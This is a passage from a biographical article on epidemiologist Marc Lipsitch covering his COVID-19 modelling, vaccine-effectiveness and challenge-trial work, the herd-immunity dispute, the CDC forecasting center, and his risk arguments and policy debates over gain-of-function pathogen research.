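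A strong seasonal effect would lower the first peak, but it would leave more people susceptible when winter came, so later outbreaks would be larger.

The team also asked how much social distancing would keep patients within the country's spare intensive care capacity, about 0.89 free beds per 10,000 adults. Distancing that cuts transmission by 60% reduces an R of 2.2 to 0.88, so cases fall. But few people become immune while it lasts, and when the measures end, R returns almost to its earlier level. In one simulation, 20 weeks of such distancing only postponed the peak, which was nearly as high as with no distancing. With seasonal transmission, the postponed peak could be even higher.

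Repeated distancing worked better in the model. It began when 35 people in 10,000 were infected and stopped when the number fell below 5. Depending on R and the season, restrictions were in force 25% to 75% of the time, possibly into 2022. Doubling intensive care capacity would have allowed restrictions to end by early or mid-2021, because more people could safely have become immune sooner.

Kissler and colleagues took no position on whether such a policy was worth the economic, social and educational harm it would cause. Their model had no age groups, so it could not show what would happen if only people at high risk kept their distance. According to KQED's *Some physical distancing may be necessary in the U.S. for years*, Grad called tailoring restrictions to those people an important idea but pointed out that they might still mix with everyone else, for instance at home. Six months later,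 the dispute over herd immunity centered on whether people at high risk could be kept apart from everyone else.

The 2022 date applied only if no vaccine or very effective treatment arrived first. Lipsitch had said in February that getting a vaccine to most of the world in time was unrealistic without extreme luck. Regulators authorized the first vaccines in December 2020, eight months after the paper appeared, which made the case for distancing until 2022 much weaker.

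The prediction of recurrent outbreaks was more accurate. The virus settled into regular circulation, as the team expected if immunity was not permanent. But the model included only changes in immunity and season, not new variants. Omicron infected many people who were immune to earlier strains, so it caused a much larger wave than waning immunity alone would have. Large waves also came outside winter. *Effectiveness of mRNA BNT162b2 Vaccine 6 Months after Vaccination* (Kertes, Baruch Gez and colleagues, 2022) describes one in Israel in June 2021, six months after the country started vaccinating.

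### The Pfizer vaccine in Israel

Israel vaccinated its population faster than almost any other country, and its largest health care organization, Clalit, had detailed records on 4.7 million people. Lipsitch and the Harvard epidemiologist Miguel Hernán joined Clalit's researchers to find out how well the Pfizer vaccine worked outside a clinical trial. They published the results in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in February 2021 as *BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine in a Nationwide Mass Vaccination Setting* (Dagan, Barda and colleagues).

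The researchers designed the study to resemble a randomized trial as closely as possible. On each day from December 20 to February 1, they paired newly vaccinated people with unvaccinated people of the same age, sex, neighborhood and population group (general Jewish, Arab or ultra-Orthodox). Each pair also matched on pregnancy, number of health conditions and how often they had received flu shots in the past five years, a rough sign of how they looked after their health. If the unvaccinated person later got the vaccine, the team stopped following both people.

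This produced 596,618 pairs. Vaccine effectiveness is the percentage by which vaccination lowers risk, and the estimates were:

| | Days 14–20 after first dose | Days 21–27 after first dose | From 7 days after second dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented infection | 46% | 60% | 92% |
| Symptomatic illness | 57% | 66% | 94% |
| Hospitalization | 74% | 78% | 87% |
| Severe disease | 62% | 80% | 92% |
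| Death | 72% | 84% | too few deaths |

The study's estimate of 94% effectiveness against symptomatic illness almost equaled the 95% in Pfizer's randomized trial. The study added much more on severe disease, because it recorded 229 severe cases and the trial recorded only 10. Estimates for less common outcomes were still uncertain. For example, the 95% confidence interval for effectiveness against hospitalization after the second dose ran from 55% to 100%.

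To check for confounding, the team used the kind of negative control that Lipsitch had promoted in 2010. The vaccine takes about 12 days to start working, so any earlier difference between the groups must have another cause. Just before day 12, the two groups had similar infection rates. When the team matched people only on age and sex, the rates diverged earlier and further, so the detailed matching had evidently removed a bias.

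The very first days were less reassuring. The unvaccinated had somewhat more infections then, probably because people who go for a vaccination tend to feel well that day. The team therefore relied on the later days, when this difference had faded. But the check covered less than two weeks and could not detect biases that arose afterward, such as vaccinated people going out more once they felt safe.

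The average follow-up was only 15 days, too short to show whether protection would last. The study also left out health care workers, nursing home residents and people confined to their homes, and many older vaccinated people had no unvaccinated match. The Alpha variant accounted for up to 80% of Israeli samples by the end of the study, but Delta and Omicron had not yet arrived. Kertes and colleagues later used another Israeli organization's data to show that antibody levels fell steadily over the six months after vaccination.

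### Deliberately infecting volunteers

In March 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine had reached a large trial, Lipsitch, the bioethicist Nir Eyal and the British epidemiologist Peter Smith proposed a faster way to test one in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*.

An ordinary vaccine trial has to wait for enough participants to catch the disease. If 1% of unvaccinated people catch it during the trial, a placebo group of 20,000 yields 200 cases. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately expose volunteers to the disease. If the dose infects half of those without protection, a placebo group of 50 yields 25 cases within weeks, enough to recognize a very good vaccine.

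Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith suggested replacing the usual large efficacy trial with a challenge trial and a larger safety study. They argued that the risk was acceptable if the volunteers were healthy young adults already at high risk of catching the virus, and received close monitoring and the best available care. This approach might deliver a vaccine months earlier and save a great many lives. In July 2020 Lipsitch spoke about the idea at a congressional briefing that Representative Bill Foster organized with 1Day Sooner, a group that represented potential volunteers.

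Liza Dawson, Jake Earl and Jeffrey Livezey replied that such trials were "too risky, too soon." They accepted that adults may take risks for other people's benefit, but thought that scientists knew too little about the disease to manage those risks. In their view, consent could not make up for this, and a death in a trial could damage public trust in research when it was most needed. Other critics doubted that results from people in their twenties would apply to people in their eighties, or that challenge trials would save time, since researchers would first have to manufacture the virus and find a suitable dose.

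The British study began in March 2021, after regulators had authorized several vaccines. Ben Killingley, Alex Mann and colleagues reported it in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. They put a small dose of the original virus into the noses of 36 unvaccinated volunteers aged 18 to 29. Eighteen of the 34 people in the main analysis became infected. Virus levels peaked about five days after exposure, 16 of the 18 had mild to moderate symptoms, and 15 had a disturbed or lost sense of smell. Rapid tests were good at detecting people with live virus. Nobody had a serious adverse event, but even if the risk were as high as 15%, there would be about a one in 20 chance of seeing none in 18 infections.

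The study therefore showed that a challenge trial was possible, but it did not test a vaccine. Pfizer began its large trial in July 2020 and had results by November, partly because so many people were catching the virus. The critics turned out to be right about timing. Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith could not have known in March that the ordinary trials would go so quickly, and their argument would have looked much better if infections had been rare that autumn.

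### The dispute over herd immunity

The Great Barrington Declaration, published on October 4, 2020, proposed letting most people return to normal life. Its authors were Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff, then at Harvard. They argued that lockdowns were doing serious damage, especially to the poor and the young, through missed childhood vaccinations, worse care for heart disease and cancer, and lost schooling. Since the risk of death was more than a thousand times higher for the old and infirm than for the young, they proposed "focused protection," in which society would protect the vulnerable while others built up immunity through infection. Their suggestions included frequent testing in nursing homes and grocery deliveries to older people.

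Lipsitch co-wrote the John Snow Memorandum, a reply published in *The Lancet* that month. The memorandum argued that uncontrolled spread among the young would reach everyone else, and that vulnerable people made up as much as 30% of the population in some regions, far too many to isolate for months. It also said there was no evidence that infection gave lasting immunity, and called on governments to keep infections low until vaccines arrived.

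Lipsitch and Bhattacharya debated the question in an online event held by the medical journal *JAMA* on November 6. Bhattacharya stressed the harm from lockdowns and the great difference in risk between old and young. Lipsitch agreed that the vulnerable needed protection, but argued that nobody had shown how to provide it while the virus spread freely around them. He thought vaccines were close enough to make delay worthwhile.

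The number of deaths under focused protection would have depended heavily on how well it worked. The United States had about 54 million people aged 65 and over. If focused protection had kept 80% of them from catching the virus, and 5% of the rest had died, roughly 540,000 people would still have died. Bhattacharya's side could reply that the existing policy was failing too, since more than 300,000 Americans died of COVID-19 in the following six months.

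Later evidence strongly supports Lipsitch on timing. Most Americans had not caught the virus by October 2020, and within months a vaccine was available that prevented about nine in ten severe cases. Older people who stayed uninfected until the spring of 2021 could have far better protection against the virus.

The evidence on immunity is more mixed. Jones and colleagues estimated that 96.4% of Americans aged 16 and over had antibodies from infection or vaccination by late 2022, yet the virus was still spreading. Infection would not have produced herd immunity that ended the epidemic permanently. But the memorandum was too pessimistic about infection's protection against severe disease, which has lasted longer than protection against reinfection.

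Whether focused protection could have worked remains unproven. Clarke and colleagues reported that in February 2022, 33% of Americans aged 65 and over had antibodies from infection, compared with 64% of those aged 18 to 49. Older people had avoided the virus more often, but most of them were vaccinated by then, and vaccines were not yet available in October 2020.

In Stanford Medicine's *Q&A with Dr. Marc Lipsitch* (2026), Lipsitch conceded that some policies, such as school closures, had stayed in force long after their benefits had diminished. He is now studying why changes in people's behavior had clear effects while the effects of large policy decisions are less certain. Bhattacharya became director of the NIH in 2025.

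### How scientists should speak in a crisis

By March 2020 Lipsitch was getting about 100 media requests a day. He and his colleagues at CCDD had decided to make public information part of their job because they thought the federal government was not responding seriously. He held a call with reporters on March 4 to answer many requests at once, and the center went on to hold more than 150 such briefings. He also briefed Canada's deputy prime minister and the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi, and advised the governor of Massachusetts and the World Health Organization.

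In *Scientific American*, Lipsitch and William Hanage urged reporters to distinguish facts from informed inferences, and both from opinion and speculation. Lipsitch classed his forecast of 40% to 70% as an informed inference. The forecast also shows how hard this advice is to follow, since he first stated the figure without its conditions about adults and countermeasures.

Lipsitch's essay "Good Science Is Good Science," published in *Boston Review* in May 2020, responded to the philosopher Jonathan Fuller. Fuller had described two traditions in epidemiology, one that relies on models and many kinds of data, and another that is skeptical of anything short of high-quality studies, preferably randomized trials. Lipsitch objected that good epidemiologists draw on both. He argued that they should use whatever evidence is available, question it, and keep collecting better data, but should not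 delay urgent decisions because of uncertainty.

### A forecasting center at the CDC

The CDC announced the Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics (CFA) in August 2021, using initial money that Congress had provided in that year's American Rescue Plan. The United States had no equivalent of its national weather service for epidemics, and in early 2020 officials had relied heavily on models from university researchers who volunteered their time.

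Lipsitch, who remained a professor at Harvard, was the first director for science. Dylan George, a specialist in outbreak forecasting who had worked in government and industry, ran operations and later became the center's director. Caitlin Rivers of Johns Hopkins University was associate director, and Rebecca Kahn, an epidemiologist from CCDD, also joined.

Omicron appeared three months later, before the center had formally opened. In December 2021 CDC modelers warned that the variant could cause a large surge as early as January, and cases reached a record that month. The warning was useful, although Omicron was already spreading rapidly in South Africa and Britain.

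In 2022 the center began publishing technical reports, starting with one on the mpox outbreak. Lipsitch told The Harvard Crimson that the reports followed a British model. Each summarized the latest understanding of an outbreak, including what was uncertain, and provided data that other researchers could download. He hoped the reports would give people a common set of facts to argue about, though he didn't expect them to end political polarization. In 2023 the center also started a national network of universities and other partners, funded with $262.5 million over five years, to develop forecasting tools and help state and local health departments use them.

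The center's biggest problem has been getting usable data, because the CDC cannot require states to share most health information and states collect it in different ways. Clalit could link vaccinations, test results and hospital records for half of Israel, and the CDC had nothing comparable. Lipsitch complained in the Stanford Medicine interview that the U.S. public health system was in many ways "still stuck in the 19th century" and that the United States had lacked reliable figures even on how many people were infected.

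Lipsitch moved from director for science to senior advisor in 2022 and held that post until June 2025. The 2025 federal workforce cuts also affected the center. In January 2026 he said the center had bipartisan support and was "still doing great work."

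## Experiments that could start a pandemic, AI and the move to Stanford

Lipsitch has argued since 2012 that scientists should not make dangerous viruses more contagious in order to study them. The usual name for this work, gain-of-function research, is much too broad. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in a May 2026 interview that it covers any experiment that gives an organism a new ability, usually through a genetic change. Most of these experiments worry nobody. He is concerned about the small category that makes an organism better at spreading or at causing disease in people, crops or other organisms "we care about."

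Lipsitch prefers the term "potential pandemic pathogen" in his papers. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) use it for a microbe that probably spreads well among people, causes serious disease, faces little existing immunity and differs genetically from anything in circulation. They did not ask for extra scrutiny of work that isolates and describes viruses found in nature.

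The dispute began with H5N1 bird flu, which by then had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that he had made a version that spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended against publishing either paper. Both papers still came out in 2012.

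*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes how the two teams and 37 colleagues agreed in January 2012 to suspend such experiments for 60 days, and how the pause lasted a year instead. Lipsitch and his Harvard colleague Barry Bloom contributed to the debate over ending it. They considered the enhanced virus a greater threat to global health than Ebola, Infection Control Today reported in *Virus experts address moratorium potentially hazardous H5N1 influenza research*.

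### From one infected worker to a pandemic

Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories working with dangerous pathogens reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Galvani considered a program of ten laboratories running for ten years, or 100 laboratory-years. At that rate, the chance of at least one infected worker is 1 − 0.998^100, or 18%.

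Most infected workers would not start a pandemic. As with imported SARS cases, an outbreak can die out by chance, or health officials can stop it early. The estimated chance that one infected worker sets off a large outbreak is 5% to 60% in simple models and about 10% to 20% in a more detailed simulation. Applying the wider range to the ten-laboratory program gives a 1% to 11% chance of a pandemic over the decade.

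Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, went on to estimate deaths. Thomas Inglesby, a physician, ran a health security center in Baltimore. Their calculation for one laboratory over one year was:

expected deaths = chance of infection × chance of spread × people infected × share who die

The first two terms give a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world, which then had 7 billion people. For the share who die, they used 1% for a greatly weakened virus and 60% for one as deadly as H5N1 then appeared to be. The result was 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. (The article gives the toll of the mildest pandemic as 2 million, but its own inputs produce 17 million, and the expected 2,000 deaths require the larger number.)

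These figures are averages over a great many years without a catastrophe and a very few with one. They also depend heavily on the fatality rate. If the virus killed one infected person in 2,000, the low estimate would fall from 2,000 deaths to about 80. Lipsitch and Inglesby acknowledged that fatality could be below 1%, and that the laboratories doing this work might be safer than most. But they had used accident rates from the United States, where standards are relatively strict, and had left out theft and deliberate misuse. A second set of accident records, from a US government institute's laboratories, implied a higher risk of 10,000 to more than 10 million expected deaths per full-time worker per year.

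### Once in 33 billion years

Fouchier replied in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He calculated that a worker in his laboratory would catch a virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years, a risk about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby had estimated. He reached this figure by multiplying several reductions in risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby responded to most of those reductions in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015).

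| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Reduction | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| None of the reported infections involved a virus, and the rate should be per worker (he had ten) | 14-fold | Zero cases in so few years could still mean a rate of up to 0.15% per laboratory-year, and many of the workers counted may seldom have been in the laboratory |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10-fold | The number is arbitrary |
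| Vaccination and antiviral drugs prevent infection | 14-fold | The 0.2% rate already reflects vaccines and prompt treatment for many pathogens |
| Vaccinated, treated workers give off less virus | 100-fold | More like 5- to 8-fold, if someone notices the infection in time |
| Exposed workers go into quarantine | 100-fold | This too assumes that someone notices |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets, not people | 2-fold | The experiments were meant to show what could happen in people |

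The weakness in Fouchier's calculation is that the safeguards can fail together. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, quarantine and drugs given after exposure cannot together reduce the risk more than tenfold, however well they work in the other nine cases. They also don't help if the accident happens outside the secure laboratory. In three incidents at the CDC that became public in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of secure laboratories because they thought it was harmless or didn't know it was contaminated.

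Fouchier was right, though, that an average for American laboratories is a poor guide to an unusually careful one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that an impartial assessor should make some allowance for this. Fouchier also noted that flu pandemics occur naturally about every 30 years, and concluded that the next one was far more likely to start naturally than in a laboratory. But by Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimates, ten laboratories would add a risk of about 1% a year to the natural risk of about 3%.

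The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific later made a much more detailed assessment. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the firm put the chance that an accident in this kind of research in the United States would cause a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply 0.1% to 1% for ten laboratories, so Gryphon's estimate was lower than theirs but far higher than Fouchier's.

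Fouchier's last argument, about ferrets, was hard to reconcile with his 2011 description of his creation as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make." If the virus was poorly suited to people, the accident risk was lower, but the experiment was also less useful as a warning. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave a hypothetical example in which one ferret strain in four is dangerous to people. The risk of the research then falls by three-quarters but remains large, and health officials who rely on its results focus on the wrong virus three times out of four. Fouchier maintained that ferrets, like mice, can teach scientists about basic mechanisms without predicting exactly what will happen in people. That is a fair defense of the research as science, but it gives less reason to consider the work urgent for public health.

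Accidents have caused epidemics before. Many scientists think the H1N1 flu that began circulating in 1977 came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, although Fouchier objected that containment was poor at the time and that nobody knows what happened. Lipsitch does not base his case on COVID-19. He told Mounk there was no definitive evidence for either a laboratory or an animal origin, and that he could have an honest discussion with someone who was 99% sure of either, but not with someone who was 100% sure.

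### Could safer research do the same job?

Defenders of the experiments say that knowing which mutations make a flu virus contagious would help health officials spot dangerous strains in animals and let manufacturers prepare vaccines against them in advance.

Lipsitch and Galvani doubted the first benefit because the effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the virus's genes. When researchers put mutations from the ferret experiments into other H5N1 strains, those strains did not gain the expected ability to attach to human cells. Surveillance was also too slow. Between 2008 and 2013, countries reported more than 1,580 outbreaks of highly pathogenic bird flu, but a leading public database received only about 1,400 H5N1 sequences from birds, most of them over eight months old when they became public.

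CDC scientists disagreed, saying they had used such mutations to assess new viruses and had sent teams to Cambodia after finding some there. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that nobody knew whether this had improved any decision, since no one had ever identified a pandemic flu strain before the pandemic began. The 2009 virus lacked a mutation that the CDC treated as a warning sign.

Developers had made many vaccines without understanding in detail how the virus spreads. An experiment explores only a few of the ways a virus might become contagious, so a vaccine stockpiled against the resulting strain might not match the one that eventually emerges.

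Lipsitch and Galvani listed safer methods, including computer models of viral proteins, laboratory tests of single proteins, viruses that cannot reproduce, and studies of seasonal flu strains to which people already have immunity. They conceded that a full understanding of transmission would eventually require work with whole viruses. Lipsitch also conceded to Mounk that the alternatives are not the same experiment, but said they provide much of the information with none of the risk.

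Because funders turn down most interesting experiments, Lipsitch compares a risky experiment with whatever else the money could buy and weighs only its additional benefit against the risk. His argument can therefore hold even if the risky experiments are useful. He and Galvani found support for this in the Nuremberg Code, the 1947 statement of research ethics, which requires that an experiment's results be unobtainable by other means. The code protects research participants, and *Gain-of-Function Research* notes that Lipsitch and his coauthors recognized this and extended its principles to bystanders. The extension seems reasonable because bystanders, unlike volunteers, cannot refuse the risk.

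The case is strongest against making bird flu more transmissible, the example Lipsitch worked on most. He and Inglesby accepted in 2014 that the comparison could have a different result for another pathogen.

### Pauses, reviews and bans

Lipsitch founded the Cambridge Working Group in 2014. It called for scientists to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until the risks and benefits had been objectively assessed. A rival group, Scientists for Science, responded that such research was essential for understanding disease and that laboratories could do it safely.

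That October the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause affected 18 of more than 250 NIH projects on these viruses. Lipsitch and Inglesby submitted their article supporting the pause to the NSABB. By January 2015 Lipsitch wanted research on potential pandemic pathogens to end for good, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dangerous pathogen research should be stopped for good*.

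Instead, the government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for proposals to enhance such pathogens, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) asked the government to publish the reviews in advance, require approval by senior officials and seek common international rules.

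The White House issued broader rules in May 2024, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described them as narrower than an earlier proposal. Lipsitch gave the new rules an A minus in a *New York Times* article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found them clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

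In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research." Lipsitch told Mounk he would have graded the order at about 95% if it had come from any other administration, but he had reservations about how this one would carry it out. NIH then suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Lipsitch said some of the suspended studies posed no plausible risk of a pandemic. The detailed policy was late, and Reason (2025) reported that some critics of gain-of-function research feared it would never come.

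It came on July 20, 2026, as the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced the 2024 rules. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in *Science*, sets out the main changes:

- The government will not fund seven categories of research, including work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or evade immunity.
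- The rules appear to cover all pathogens, not a fixed list.
- An independent board, due by October 26, reviews doubtful cases, which funding agencies used to judge themselves.
- Scientists who break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for five years.

Lipsitch had wanted strict limits for more than a decade, but the new policy did not satisfy him. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying that the ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive." He worried that its vague wording would discourage research that posed almost no risk. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to frighten scientists away from infectious disease research altogether. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*,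 the government planned to implement the policy in mid-November 2026. The 40 projects were still suspended in September.

Lipsitch probably influenced the terms of the debate, particularly the demand for numbers. His articles, his submission to the NSABB and a 2023 response to a White House request for comments, *Response to OSTP RFI on Policies for Oversight of DURC and P3CO*, show that he took part at several stages, but not that officials acted because of him. Although Harvard Gazette's *Should scientists experiment with highly contagious pathogens* attributed the 2014 pause to the kind of concerns he was raising, many other scientists shared them, and the CDC had just had its accidents.

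### Collaborators, funding and AI

Inglesby has been Lipsitch's most frequent collaborator on this work. They wrote the 2023 response with Anita Cicero and Melissa Hopkins of Johns Hopkins and David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who had also written with Lipsitch about the 2014 pause. Since 2023 Lipsitch has belonged to a World Health Organization advisory group on the responsible use of the life sciences.

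From 2020 to 2025 he held a grant from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on catastrophic risks, for research and policy activities on biosafety and biosecurity. The grant gave him a financial interest in the subject, but he had published his main arguments years earlier. Fouchier also had an interest, as he disclosed in his letter, because the European Union and NIH funded his ferret research. Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked for risk assessors with no stake in the outcome.

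AI appears only rarely in the record of Lipsitch's biosecurity work. His CV lists about 120 talks and meetings between 2020 and early 2025, and only one has AI in its title, "Biosecurity in the Age of A.I.," held at the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center in Italy in May and June 2023. The CV lists him as a participant, which does not establish that he endorsed any statement from the meeting. When Mounk mentioned a man in Australia who had used AI systems to help design a cancer vaccine for a dog, and asked whether medical rules were too strict, Lipsitch talked about research ethics and did not discuss AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) covers a part of the July 2026 policy that Lipsitch did not address in his published comments on it.

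### Stanford

Lipsitch told Stanford Medicine he was excited about his new post, which spans medicine, biology and international security. He said he could make biosecurity, which he had pursued alongside his main job at Harvard, a formal part of his work, and that he would be among evolutionary biologists and ecologists who could help him with serotype replacement. He is still trying to predict which strains will spread after vaccination, now with the aim of choosing vaccines that minimize disease.

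In biosecurity, Lipsitch wants to work out how to regulate dangerous experiments without stifling important discoveries, which requires judging how valuable risky research is. He and a Harvard undergraduate recently examined the claim that finding new viruses in nature leads to vaccines against them, and found that it seldom has. Serious vaccine development usually began only after a large human outbreak, especially one that affected wealthy people in the West, or when governments feared that someone would use the virus as a weapon. Whole families of viruses already known to infect people still have no vaccine.

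The study dealt with viruses from wild animals, as Lipsitch reminded Mounk, so it does not directly test the benefits of making new viruses in a laboratory. But defenders of both kinds of research assume that early warning will lead to early action. H5N1, for example, has spread to cattle and several other mammals, yet in January 2026 Lipsitch described surveillance of the virus as very limited.
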